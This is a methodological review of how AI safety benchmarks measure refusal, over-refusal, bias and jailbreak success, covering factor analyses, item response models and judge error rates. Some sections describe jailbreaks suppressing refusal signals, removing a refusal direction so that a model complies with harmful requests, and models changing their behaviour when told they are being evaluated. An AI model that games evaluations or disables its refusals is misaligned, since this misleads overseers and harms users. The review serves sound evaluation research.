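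A larger difficulty is that format and concept hardly vary independently. The paper's inventory lists ten refusal benchmarks, eight for reasoning and two for comprehension, which makes 190 pairs. Language models judge the responses in nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and in none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. If format is coded by whether a language model judges the responses, the pairs divide as follows.

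| | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 65 | 9 |
| Different concept | 26 | 90 |

All nine pairs that share a concept but differ in format include the multiple-choice test from SG-Bench. Of the 26 pairs that share a format but differ in concept, ten also include that test, and the other 16 pair a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark. Those 16 are a poor test of whether concept matters, because the study found that capability concepts are barely distinguishable.

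An invented example shows how much depends on the SG-Bench test. Suppose that format has no effect at all. The refusal benchmarks correlate at 0.5 with one another, the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks also correlate at 0.5 with one another, and the two groups are unrelated. The regression then gives these results:

| What the SG-Bench multiple-choice test really measures | Format coefficient | Concept coefficient |
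|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Capability | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The coefficients in the second row are close to the published ones, even though the data behind them contain no format effect, only one mislabeled benchmark. Even in the first row, the format coefficient is 0.22, because reasoning and comprehension are labeled as different concepts but behave as one. The example shows that the regression cannot separate a judge effect from the difference between refusal and capability, though format may still matter in the real data.

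The overlap also helps explain why the three-format coding gives a smaller format coefficient. That coding splits the reasoning benchmarks between multiple choice and matching a reference answer. If benchmarks in these two formats correlate well, the correlation counts as evidence for concept and against format. Desai and colleagues found that the two groups do not separate cleanly.

### Does the multiple-choice test measure refusal?

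In Desai and colleagues' cluster analysis, the SG-Bench multiple-choice test clusters with other multiple-choice tests and apart from the judged refusal benchmarks. Mou, Zhang and Ye built the test for *SG-Bench* (2024) from 1,442 harmful requests. The model sees a request with two answers, one harmful and one that refuses, and must choose the better one while putting harmlessness first. Mou and colleagues class both this test and a task in which models label replies safe or unsafe as tests of discrimination, meaning the ability to tell harmful text from harmless text. Desai and colleagues put the labelling task under safety detection but the multiple-choice test under refusal.

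The original results support the first classification. Mou and colleagues gave 13 models all the tasks, which were based on the same requests. Failures on the multiple-choice test have a rank correlation of about −0.15 with failures under jailbreak attacks and about 0.43 with failures on the labelling task. Thirteen models are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero, but some models performed very differently on the multiple-choice test than under jailbreak attacks. Llama 3 8B gave harmful replies to 7 percent of the jailbreak prompts but failed 66 percent of the multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing. ChatGLM3-6B showed the opposite pattern, with harmful replies to 35 percent of the prompts and failures on 9 percent of the questions.

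Refusing to answer can lower the score. Llama 2 13B failed 31.6 percent of the multiple-choice questions, including 13.9 percent where it declined to choose an answer. Desai and colleagues likewise count a refusal as wrong on any benchmark with a correct answer. A very cautious model could therefore do well on the judged refusal benchmarks and badly on this multiple-choice benchmark.

The test correlates at 0.50 with multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test and at 0.51 with a free-response test of synthetic reasoning, which also makes multiple choice a doubtful explanation. Something else the tests have in common, perhaps that they require following an unusual instruction, would explain these correlations better. Choosing a refusal from a list is also a different task from refusing, so changing the format here probably changes the construct.

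### Newer models and a second judge

Desai and colleagues tested whether older, weaker models produced the pattern by repeating their analyses separately on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released since. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The ninth, a control comparison, kept its direction but became statistically uncertain with half the models. With the judge-or-not coding, the gap between the format and concept coefficients was 0.58 for the whole panel, 0.43 for the older models and 0.84 for the newer ones. The opposition between refusal and over-refusal was weaker among the newer models (−0.30) than among the older ones (−0.51).

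The team also rescored four benchmarks with Llama-3.3-70B to check whether the results depended on its default judge, Qwen3-30B. All nine results held, and the coefficient gap was still 0.58. Several other refusal benchmarks had their own specialised judges, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the results, though a bias shared by all the judges is still possible.

Neither check separates the effect of format from that of concept, because each benchmark has the same format in every version. The larger gap among newer models could mean that judge effects are growing, or that refusal and capability are becoming less closely related.

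### Bias benchmarks and the relabelling test

The bias benchmarks come closer to a crossed design, since several give separate scores for race and gender. If the scores captured bias against a particular group, two benchmarks' gender scores should correlate more strongly than one benchmark's gender and race scores. Desai and colleagues found that the correlations within a benchmark were instead higher, by an average of 0.72. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, different benchmarks' scores for the same group must correlate at 0.28 or less on average. Real links between racial and gender bias could raise the correlations within a benchmark, but they would not explain such low correlations between benchmarks. Differences in scoring format or in how each benchmark defines bias might explain them.

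Noise is another possible explanation, because the study does not correct its correlations for reliability. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, measured reliability separately. They ran ten tools for detecting gender bias about occupations on ten leading models. Eight tools gave usable rankings, which agreed no better than chance (Kendall's W was 0.07, where 1 is complete agreement). Models mostly favoured women when forced to choose between candidates, but tended to follow the stereotype in free writing.

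No tool's reliability was above 0.57, so the tools were likely to agree poorly. Guey and colleagues then added six weaker models to create larger differences. One tool's reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71, but agreement between tools stayed near chance, and the team concluded that the tools probably measure different things. That may be right, but another tool's reliability rose only from 0.11 to 0.22. Two tools with reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.22 would correlate at only about 0.40 even if they measured the same thing.

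The relabelling test checks whether a single benchmark has the wrong name. Desai and colleagues applied it to accuracy on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of whether models rely on social stereotypes. The average absolute correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23), so it is closer to reasoning than to bias. A fairness score from another benchmark, DecodingTrust, was closer to knowledge than to bias by 0.14. The over-refusal score from OR-Bench, used as a control, was closer to other over-refusal scores than to any of three capability concepts, by at least 0.52.

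BBQ's questions make the result plausible. In one example, a model reads only that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may reason badly. The distinction matters in practice because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark score that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

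However, the relabelling test does not control for format. BBQ accuracy is a share of correct answers, like most reasoning scores, whereas several other bias scores are differences between groups. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), an item-level analysis of 100 open models on 16 benchmarks, also found that BBQ follows reasoning. BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with a general reasoning factor and at −0.06 with a safety factor. The jailbreak benchmarks followed the safety factor, but they also differ from BBQ in format, so this contrast does not show whether format or concept is responsible. Better evidence comes from within WildJailbreak, where harmful prompts mainly followed the safety factor and harmless prompts leaned towards reasoning. Format is unlikely to explain this split, because both sets of prompts call for a free-form reply.

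### What a crossed replication would need

Some of the missing combinations would be easy to add. A language model could judge free responses to reasoning problems, and human readers or a keyword rule could label the refusal replies that Desai and colleagues have already released. Judge and concept would then vary separately. A replication would also have to control reply length, because the study allowed 5 tokens (short pieces of text) for multiple-choice answers and 200 for replies to refusal prompts.

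*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) held the questions constant, giving five models the same 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On questions that test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the average safety score was 19.6 percentage points higher in the open-ended form. The rise was 32.9 points for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 2.9 for GPT-5.2. The two forms still ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.80, though five models are far too few for a reliable correlation. Scores can therefore shift a lot without much change in ranking, and Desai and colleagues' correlations would miss such shifts because they measure only ranking. Gringras also changed the scorer along with the format, using a language-model judge only for open-ended replies, so the study cannot show which change caused the shift.

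Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, show how to separate scoring format from concept. They wrote 300 pairs of situations for AI agents. The two situations in each pair differ in one safety-relevant fact, such as whether a policy permits an upload. In separate tasks, six models judged whether the action was safe, decided whether to admit it at a checkpoint, and freely chose what to do next. The team measured how much the fact changed each response, for each model and each of four kinds of fact. Across these 24 combinations, the fact's effects on judging and on checkpoint decisions had a rank correlation of 0.82, but its effects on judging and on free choice had a rank correlation of only 0.47.

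The checkpoint differs from free choice in both wording and available actions, so Chen and colleagues varied the two separately. Checkpoint wording increased the effect of the safety fact in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 percentage points. The effect of the available actions varied in size and direction between models. A replication of the benchmark study could cross answer format with scorer in the same way.

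It would also need several benchmarks for each combination of concept and format, so that the comparison doesn't depend on any single test. People who have not seen the correlations should assign finer concept labels, and the analysis should report each benchmark's reliability and account for general ability, which Desai and colleagues leave to future work. For refusal, it may be better to leave out multiple choice and vary the judge, the wording and the prompt set, since a model that picks a refusal from two options has not declined a request.

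## How many things refusal benchmarks measure

Correlations between benchmarks treat each score as one quantity, but a single score can mix several tendencies. *Item response theory* can detect such a mixture because it uses the pass or fail result on each test item instead of the total score. Three teams applied it to refusal and other safety benchmarks in 2026. One concluded that safety has a single main dimension, another found three dimensions across eight benchmarks, and the third needed more than one dimension for HarmBench alone.

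### A prompt as a test item

The theory treats each target model as a test-taker and each prompt as an *item*. Desai and colleagues used the simplest version, in which items differ only in difficulty. The two-parameter version also allows some items to separate models more sharply than others:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

As before, θ is the model's level on the factor and *b* the item's difficulty. The new term, *a*, is the item's discrimination. On a harmful prompt, a pass usually means declining. For a prompt with a difficulty of 0.5, the formula gives these chances of passing:

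| Target model's level (θ) | Sharp prompt (*a* = 2) | Blunt prompt (*a* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 56% |
| 2.5 | 98% | 73% |

The information a prompt provides about a model's level is *a*²P(1 − P). At θ = 0.5, this equals 1.00 for the sharp prompt and 0.06 for the blunt one. At θ = 2.5, the sharp prompt provides only 0.07, because such a strict model almost always passes it.

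If one factor is enough, two models with the same θ have the same chance of passing any given item, regardless of the item's topic or who built the models. Differences in difficulty don't require a second factor. If a model declines weapons requests but answers fraud requests, the fraud items may just be harder to pass. But if other models consistently do the reverse, no single ordering of the items by difficulty fits both groups of models, and the researcher needs a separate θ for each kind of request.

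### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected replies from 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,067 usable items in total. They estimated each model's θ separately on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the eight estimates for the 134 models that had a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent and three 77 percent.

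The team named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, both depend on strictness and correlate with each other at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult subset of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, depends on the same factor in the opposite direction. Its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77.

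Rivera and colleagues' factors can have opposite effects on different benchmarks, so they can represent one tendency that raises one score and lowers the other, which Desai and colleagues' analysis of refusal and over-refusal could not do. When Rivera and colleagues fitted one factor directly to all the items, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench loaded at about 0.9 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64. A general tendency to decline requests therefore explains much of both kinds of score, but not all. A correlation of −0.77 leaves about 40 percent of the variance unshared, and some models may be better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

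The other two factors are harder to interpret. Rivera and colleagues list five benchmarks as tests of harm refusal, but only three group together. AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful requests, groups with Health-ORSC, a set of health prompts. Do-Not-Answer, which also tests refusal, groups with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Rivera and colleagues caution that their factor names summarise patterns of loadings and are not necessarily validated constructs.

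The paper's table of judges suggests another explanation.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language model (fine-tuned for SORRY-Bench) |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer, TruthfulQA | Classifier; learned text metric |

All four benchmarks that use a language-model judge fall on one factor, and both that use string matching fall on another. If the eight benchmarks were split at random into groups of four, two and two, this would happen once in 210 times. Rivera and colleagues do not discuss the overlap, which is an inference from their tables. The odds are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because the pattern was noticed after the results were known. Still, construct and scoring method coincide so closely that the factor analysis cannot separate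 them.

Either explanation could produce most of the results. If language-model judges tend to label hedged replies as refusals, models that hedge a lot would score high on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and low on OR-Bench-Hard, as would models that really decline more. String matching could similarly link AdvBench with Health-ORSC if some developers train their models to use stock phrases. Rivera and colleagues treat contextual harm as distinct from strictness partly because AdvBench and Health-ORSC do not share the trade-off with over-refusal. But their only over-refusal benchmark uses a language-model judge, so a difference between judges would also explain this. The two factors correlate at 0.65, which is also plausible for one construct measured by two methods.

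The paper's appendices test the effects of the number of factors, the extraction method and the form of the item response model, but not the effect of the judge. They do show that judges matter in other ways. When the team collected replies from the same models again, verdicts changed on a median of 2.8 percent of items with the Do-Not-Answer classifier and 25 percent with the TruthfulQA metric. The appendices also suggest that lenient judging may explain why HarmBench was the only benchmark where allowing a minimum chance of passing improved the fit.

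Rescoring the stored AdvBench replies with a language model as judge would be a direct test. If AdvBench then moved to the strictness factor, the separate factor would largely be a product of string matching. If it stayed with Health-ORSC, the two benchmarks would have something else in common.

The number of factors is also uncertain. Some statistical criteria favour three and others two, and Rivera and colleagues conclude only that there are at least two. Because there are only eight benchmarks, two of the three factors each depend on just two benchmarks. The panel of 192 models is large, but the models are not very independent, since 36 of them come from Alibaba.

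### Short tests and suspicious answers

Rivera and colleagues also used the item estimates to shorten the benchmarks. They chose 25 informative items for each factor and tested them on models not used in the selection. The short tests ranked those models much as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.94 for strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of 25 items reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection mattered mainly for truthfulness. Choosing each item based on the model's earlier answers required fewer items. About ten recovered the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

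The short tests are good substitutes for the full benchmarks, but they reproduce any faults in the full scores. If part of the strictness score comes from how language models judge hedged replies, a short test made of the items that best predict that score will also depend on those judgments.

The same estimates can help detect scores that don't reflect a model's ordinary behaviour. A model that passes hard items and fails easy ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total looks normal. Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When the models applied this caution only to some prompts, the method detected it in 90 percent or more of runs, at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. When they applied it to every prompt, the method detected only 35 percent, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary strict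 one. Comparing each model's θ with its own earlier value detected most of the remaining cases. The models were only prompted to be cautious, and a model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to detect.

### Inside HarmBench

Rivera and colleagues gave each model a single θ for all of HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues tested whether one θ is enough, using HELM Safety's results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. A model passed an item only if both of HELM's language-model judges gave its reply a perfect rating. The items were 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

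The team hid a fifth of the responses, fitted each version of the item response model to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five different splits. They measured error by log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the version assigned to each hidden response.

| Version | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Same 67% chance of passing for every response (calculated for comparison) | 0.634 |
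| One factor, two parameters per item | 0.470 |
| One factor, equal discriminations | 0.330 |
| One factor, with a minimum chance of passing | 0.322 |
| Three factors, equal discriminations | 0.263 |
| Three factors, two parameters per item | 0.258 |
| Seven factors, one per harm topic | 0.255 |

The best one-factor version has an error of 0.322, against 0.258 for the version with three factors, one for each kind of item. This means the typical probability given to the correct outcome rises from about 72 to 77 percent. The three-factor version had the lower error in every split, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to which responses happened to be hidden. However, one factor achieves about 83 percent of the three-factor version's improvement over the constant guess, although some of that comes from knowing which items are hard. Stewart and colleagues are right that one dimension is too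 few, but a general tendency still seems to account for much of the difference between models.

The two-parameter version has the worst result in the table, probably because the estimation procedure failed to find a good solution. This version includes the equal-discrimination version as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well, but it fits much worse. On AIC, an index that adds a penalty for each parameter to the lack of fit, it scores 25,806 against 17,158 (lower is better), and the extra parameters account for only about 800 of the gap.

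Rivera and colleagues describe a related problem with small panels of models. They split their models into two halves, fitted HarmBench separately to each, and picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half. Those items kept only 38 percent of their estimated discrimination in the other half, or 76 percent when the team added assumptions that limit extreme estimates.

Comparing 0.470 with 0.258 would greatly overstate the case for three factors. The equal-discrimination versions avoid the problem, and their error falls from 0.330 to 0.263, about the same improvement as in the main comparison. Stewart and colleagues' conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the faulty fit.

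The copyright items are the most distinct. Their factor has an estimated correlation of 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with contextual ones, while the factors for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends largely on having memorised it. A model that cannot recall a song's lyrics may pass the item without any tendency to refuse.

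Without the copyright items, separate factors help much less. The error falls from 0.293 with one factor to 0.278 with two. The improvement appeared in all five splits, but part of it could come from a poor one-factor fit, because both versions used two parameters per item, the form that caused problems in the main analysis. Rivera and colleagues' HarmBench data has 296 items, 196 of them direct requests, which suggests that they left copyright out. Their single θ may therefore approximate their HarmBench data better than it would HELM's version.

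The same two judges rated every reply in this study, so a change of judge cannot explain the three factors. The form of the prompt could explain part of the split, because direct and contextual items present requests differently. A researcher who considers this a difference in method would treat the correlation of 0.785 as a sign of method variance within one construct, but the statistics also fit the view that spotting harm in a long scenario is a separate skill and therefore a second construct.

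Stewart and colleagues then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If HarmBench measured only refusal, models with the same θ should pass each item equally often, whichever developer made them. Pass rates differed on 13 of the 398 items, by a strict criterion that adjusts for the number of items tested. When the team matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one item still showed a difference. This is consistent with the single score having combined different behaviours.

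The fall from 13 to 1 is less decisive than it looks. Under a looser criterion applied to each item separately, the number of flagged items falls only from 94 to 50, when chance alone would produce about 20. The team also warns that matching on narrower scores can hide real differences. If one developer's models are better at declining contextual requests, their contextual θ will be higher, and matching on it will remove the advantage the comparison was meant to detect.

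### One dimension in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that safety is primarily unidimensional. They sent the 315 harmful prompts in the MultiJail benchmark, each in ten languages, to 61 configurations of 16 commercial models, ten times each. GPT-5.2 judged the replies. They then calculated *eigenvalues*, which show how much of the variation each successive dimension accounts for. The first was 7.37 times as large as the second, well above the ratio of 3 that they required for treating the data as one-dimensional. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

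A high ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because two closely related factors also produce one. If a large set of items divides equally between two factors that correlate at *r*, and all the loadings are the same, the ratio is roughly

(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Stewart and colleagues' correlation of 0.785 between direct and contextual requests would give a ratio of 8.3, higher than MultiJail's. Two factors correlated at 0.76 would produce MultiJail's ratio, and two correlated at 0.54 would produce XSafety's. The two teams' results are therefore compatible. Zhang and colleagues asked whether one dimension dominates, while Stewart and colleagues asked whether adding others improves prediction, and both can be true.

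A better argument for a single dimension is that items about the same kind of harm show little tendency to succeed or fail together after accounting for each configuration's θ. Zhang and colleagues found an average residual correlation of 0.027 within a harm category and 0.004 between categories, both far below the usual warning level of 0.2. The models are therefore unlikely to have largely independent refusal tendencies for each topic. In Stewart and colleagues' seven-factor version, the topics other than copyright also correlate strongly, often at 0.65 to 0.85.

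Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a multitrait-multimethod design, with harm categories as the constructs and benchmarks as the methods. Different benchmarks' scores for the same category agreed more closely than a single benchmark's scores for different categories in only four of ten categories. A general tendency to refuse would produce this pattern, but so would each benchmark's use of the same procedure for all its categories.

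The multilingual study is also narrower than its conclusion suggests. It used only harmful prompts and one judge, so it could not have found separate factors for over-refusal, truthfulness or type of judge. The 61 configurations are mostly the same 16 models at different randomness settings. θ varied about ten times as much between models as between settings of one model, so the panel is closer to 16 models from five developers than to 61 separate ones. Some of xAI's Grok configurations gave unsafe replies up to 28 percent of the time, while no configuration from another developer exceeded 12 percent. That difference alone might make the first dimension large.

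The study's item response model also exposed faults in the benchmark, because it includes terms for the language and for each prompt's unexpected difficulty in that language. For instance, the Bengali translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into a question about warming one up. The judge labelled only 43 percent of the replies safe, even though answering that question doesn't help with theft.

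Zhang and colleagues also infer that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. A factor across models cannot establish this, because it describes how models differ from each other, not the process inside any of them. Suppose every model had a separate mechanism for each topic, but some developers trained all of these mechanisms harder than other developers did. Refusal would then have one dominant factor across models even though no model used a shared mechanism. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether the mechanism is shared.

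### Harmfulness and refusal inside the network

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. A *direction* is a pattern of change in those numbers that researchers can add or remove while the model runs. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), adding one direction made a model refuse harmless instructions, and removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues cite this paper to support their single dimension.

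*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later extracted 11 refusal directions from the Gemma-2-9B model and compared them by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The direction for safety refusals had cosines of 0.88 and 0.89 with those for hate speech and help with crime, but only 0.55 with the one for incomplete requests. Removing the safety direction from three models cut over-refusal and most refusals of harmful requests to nearly zero, but the refusal rate stayed at about 0.3 to 0.5 for requests that models decline for reasons other than safety. Over-refusal and refusals of harmful requests thus seem to share a mechanism, which fits Rivera and colleagues' strictness factor, while other refusals partly depend on something else.

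A model may also recognise that a request is harmful without declining it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined models' internal activity at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting after the instruction. When a model answered a harmful request, its activity at the end of the instruction tended to resemble its activity for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt it tended to resemble its activity for requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

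To test whether these signals play different roles, Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly". But pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push made the model refuse when asked to carry out the instruction. Some jailbreaks also weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact.

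Harmfulness here means the model's recognition that a *request* is harmful. Harmfulness scores rate the *reply*, so these experiments do not validate them. The experiments do show that a model can fail a refusal item either because it did not recognise the harm or because it recognised the harm and complied anyway. A refusal rate counts both failures the same way, although a developer would probably need different remedies for them.

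*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) extended the finding to GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The cosine similarity between the model's harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and its later refusal direction was 0.16. But the separation depends on where and how one measures it. The similarity was 0.49 within the written reasoning, and 0.98 when both directions came from the end of the instruction, where the examples used to define them overlap.

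The causal evidence also varies between models. When Reblitz-Richardson pushed replies along the harmfulness direction, 33 percent of the judgments changed in a Qwen model and 23 percent in a Llama model. The Llama result disappeared in a stricter test that compared the push with random pushes of equal strength, so the causal evidence comes only from the Qwen model.

Reblitz-Richardson also found that refusal in OLMo-3-7B depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal also responded to broader moral content, much as the model's moral judgments did. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear. These are small experiments on a few models, but they matter for Borsboom and colleagues' view that a valid score requires an attribute that causes it. Two models could get the same refusal score through different processes, and a factor analysis of their scores would not show the difference.

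### When a score is a deliberate composite

A defender of safety scores could reply that they don't have to measure just one thing. Doctors calculate a newborn's Apgar score by rating heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour from 0 to 2 each and adding the ratings. The total is useful even though no one assumes that a single attribute causes all five. A safety score might similarly combine refusal, truthfulness and other behaviours because a buyer or regulator cares about all of them.

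This is a good defence of some scores. If HarmBench is a composite of direct, contextual and copyright requests, the three factors are no objection to it. Stewart and colleagues accept that ranking models on overall safety with a composite is sometimes enough. But each component still has to be valid, because averaging doesn't correct a test that counts a failure of memory as a refusal.

A composite also needs a justification for its weights, since they can decide which model scores higher. In an invented example, model A is strict and model B is more willing to answer.

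| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests declined | 95% | 85% |
| Harmless requests answered | 60% | 90% |
| Average of two refusal benchmarks and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Average of five refusal benchmarks and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Adding three more refusal benchmarks reverses the ranking even though neither model has changed. Rivera and colleagues make the same criticism of unweighted averages, which give extra weight to any behaviour that several similar benchmarks measure. A model can then raise its overall score by refusing more of everything.

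Statistical consistency is a poor guide to how benchmarks should be weighted in an average. Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then estimated the resulting ranking from 25 items. The estimate's correlation with the full ranking was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three scores increased with strictness. The reversed average is a cleaner measure of strictness, but it rewards models for refusing harmless requests. On that average, A would score 0.77 and B 0.60. Someone who wants models to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones should keep the original direction, even though strictness then raises two of the scores and lowers the third.

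A composite score can show that a model did better overall on the listed behaviours with the stated weights. If there is evidence that the total predicts an outcome people care about, it can also support a decision, as the Apgar score helps doctors identify newborns who need attention. A safety composite would need similar evidence, for example that higher-scoring models cause fewer serious incidents in use. A higher total cannot show that one model refuses harmful requests more reliably than another, because the difference may come entirely from another component. A buyer who needs to know about refusal has to look at the refusal score itself.

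## Definitions and judge errors in jailbreak success rates

An attack success rate measures how often jailbreaks work, but researchers disagree about what counts as working, and some give each harmful request a single try while others give it hundreds. Judges also make mistakes, and may make more of them on one target model than on another. Two models that are equally easy to jailbreak can therefore get quite different rates.

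### From a concept to a number

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when researchers can meaningfully compare two success rates. It describes measurement as starting with a broad concept such as safety, which people understand in different ways. Researchers then define which replies count as success, which requests matter and what the attacker may do. They apply that definition using a particular judge and set of prompts to produce the success rate.

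Many studies use a judge to measure "safety" but never define the word. Nobody can say how accurate a judge is without a definition of what it should detect.

On this account, a comparison of two rates is sound if the quantities behind them are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and each rate estimates its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Even if the doctors recorded every death correctly, the comparison would be meaningless.

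Poorly chosen requests can undermine validity even when the judge makes no errors. JailbreakRadar, a benchmark of 160 supposedly harmful requests, reported success rates of 31 to 52 percent with no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that some were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's usage policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. JailbreakRadar had reported a success rate of over 80 percent for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is a poor measure of safety if most of the requests are acceptable or doubtful.

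### One try or 392

Comparing success rates that were counted differently can break conceptual coherence. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 percent for their own attack method and 31 percent for an older one on the same model. For their own method, they collected 392 replies to each request, used a scoring model to choose the most promising one, and had the judge rate it. For the older method, they collected one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the 89 percent as the rate of at least one success in 392 tries, a simplification they found makes only a modest difference.

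If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. The same model would have a success rate of 1 percent by one rule and 98 percent by the other.

The one-try success rate and the rate of at least one success in many tries generally can't be converted into each other. Suppose model A has a 1 percent chance of complying with any request on each try, while model B always complies with 1 percent of requests and never with the rest. Both have a one-try rate of 1 percent, but over 392 tries A's rate of at least one success reaches 98 percent, while B's stays at 1 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues found a smaller divergence in the Llama 2 models. The one-try rate stayed near 20 percent under most text-generation settings, but the rate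 of at least one success in 49 tries rose under settings that gave more requests a small chance of success.

They also sent JailbreakRadar's requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack and counted a request as a success if any of 50 replies passed the judge. The success rate was 83 percent. In the original study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88 percent on this model, with a similar number of tries but a different judge. A success rate that allows many tries should therefore be compared with a no-attack baseline that allows the same number.

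Either rule can be right, depending on the threat. Someone who can retry freely needs only one success, while the one-try rate better describes what happens when a person asks once.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1 percent of failed attempts as successful, and its errors are independent, the measured jailbreak success rate for a model that never complies will be 98 percent over 392 tries. Errors on replies to the same request are probably correlated, which would lower this figure.

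In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack method that relies on many tries had the highest reported success rate of those compared, but the lowest after correcting for false alarms. The correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. It doesn't count any successes the judge missed, so the corrected rates may be too low.

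### Errors that differ between models

The effect of a judge's errors on a one-try rate is easy to calculate. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it labels as successes. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as successes. If the true success rate is 0.5, for example, half the replies are real successes, of which the judge flags a share equal to the TPR, and half are failures, of which it flags a share equal to the FPR. In general,

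expected rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The models nevertheless appear at 0.46 and 0.60. These error rates reproduce the result:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
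| Judge's accuracy | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80 |
| Expected rate | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

If the true success rate is 0.5 and the judge is 80 percent accurate, the expected measured rate can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70. Researchers therefore need the judge's false positive and false negative rates for each model, even if its accuracy is the same on every model.

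If the judge has the same error rates for every model, the expected gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With model B's error rates, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6, but the order stays the same. Error rates that differ between models can change the order. These differences are an example of model-by-judge variance in generalizability theory, and two metrics that use the same judge will share them.

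Even uniform errors matter when a decision depends on a threshold. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, a model that complies with 5 percent of harmful requests will appear to comply with 33 percent. The errors cancel only at a true rate of 75 percent. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes, the raw rate is unbiased in general only if the judge is perfect.

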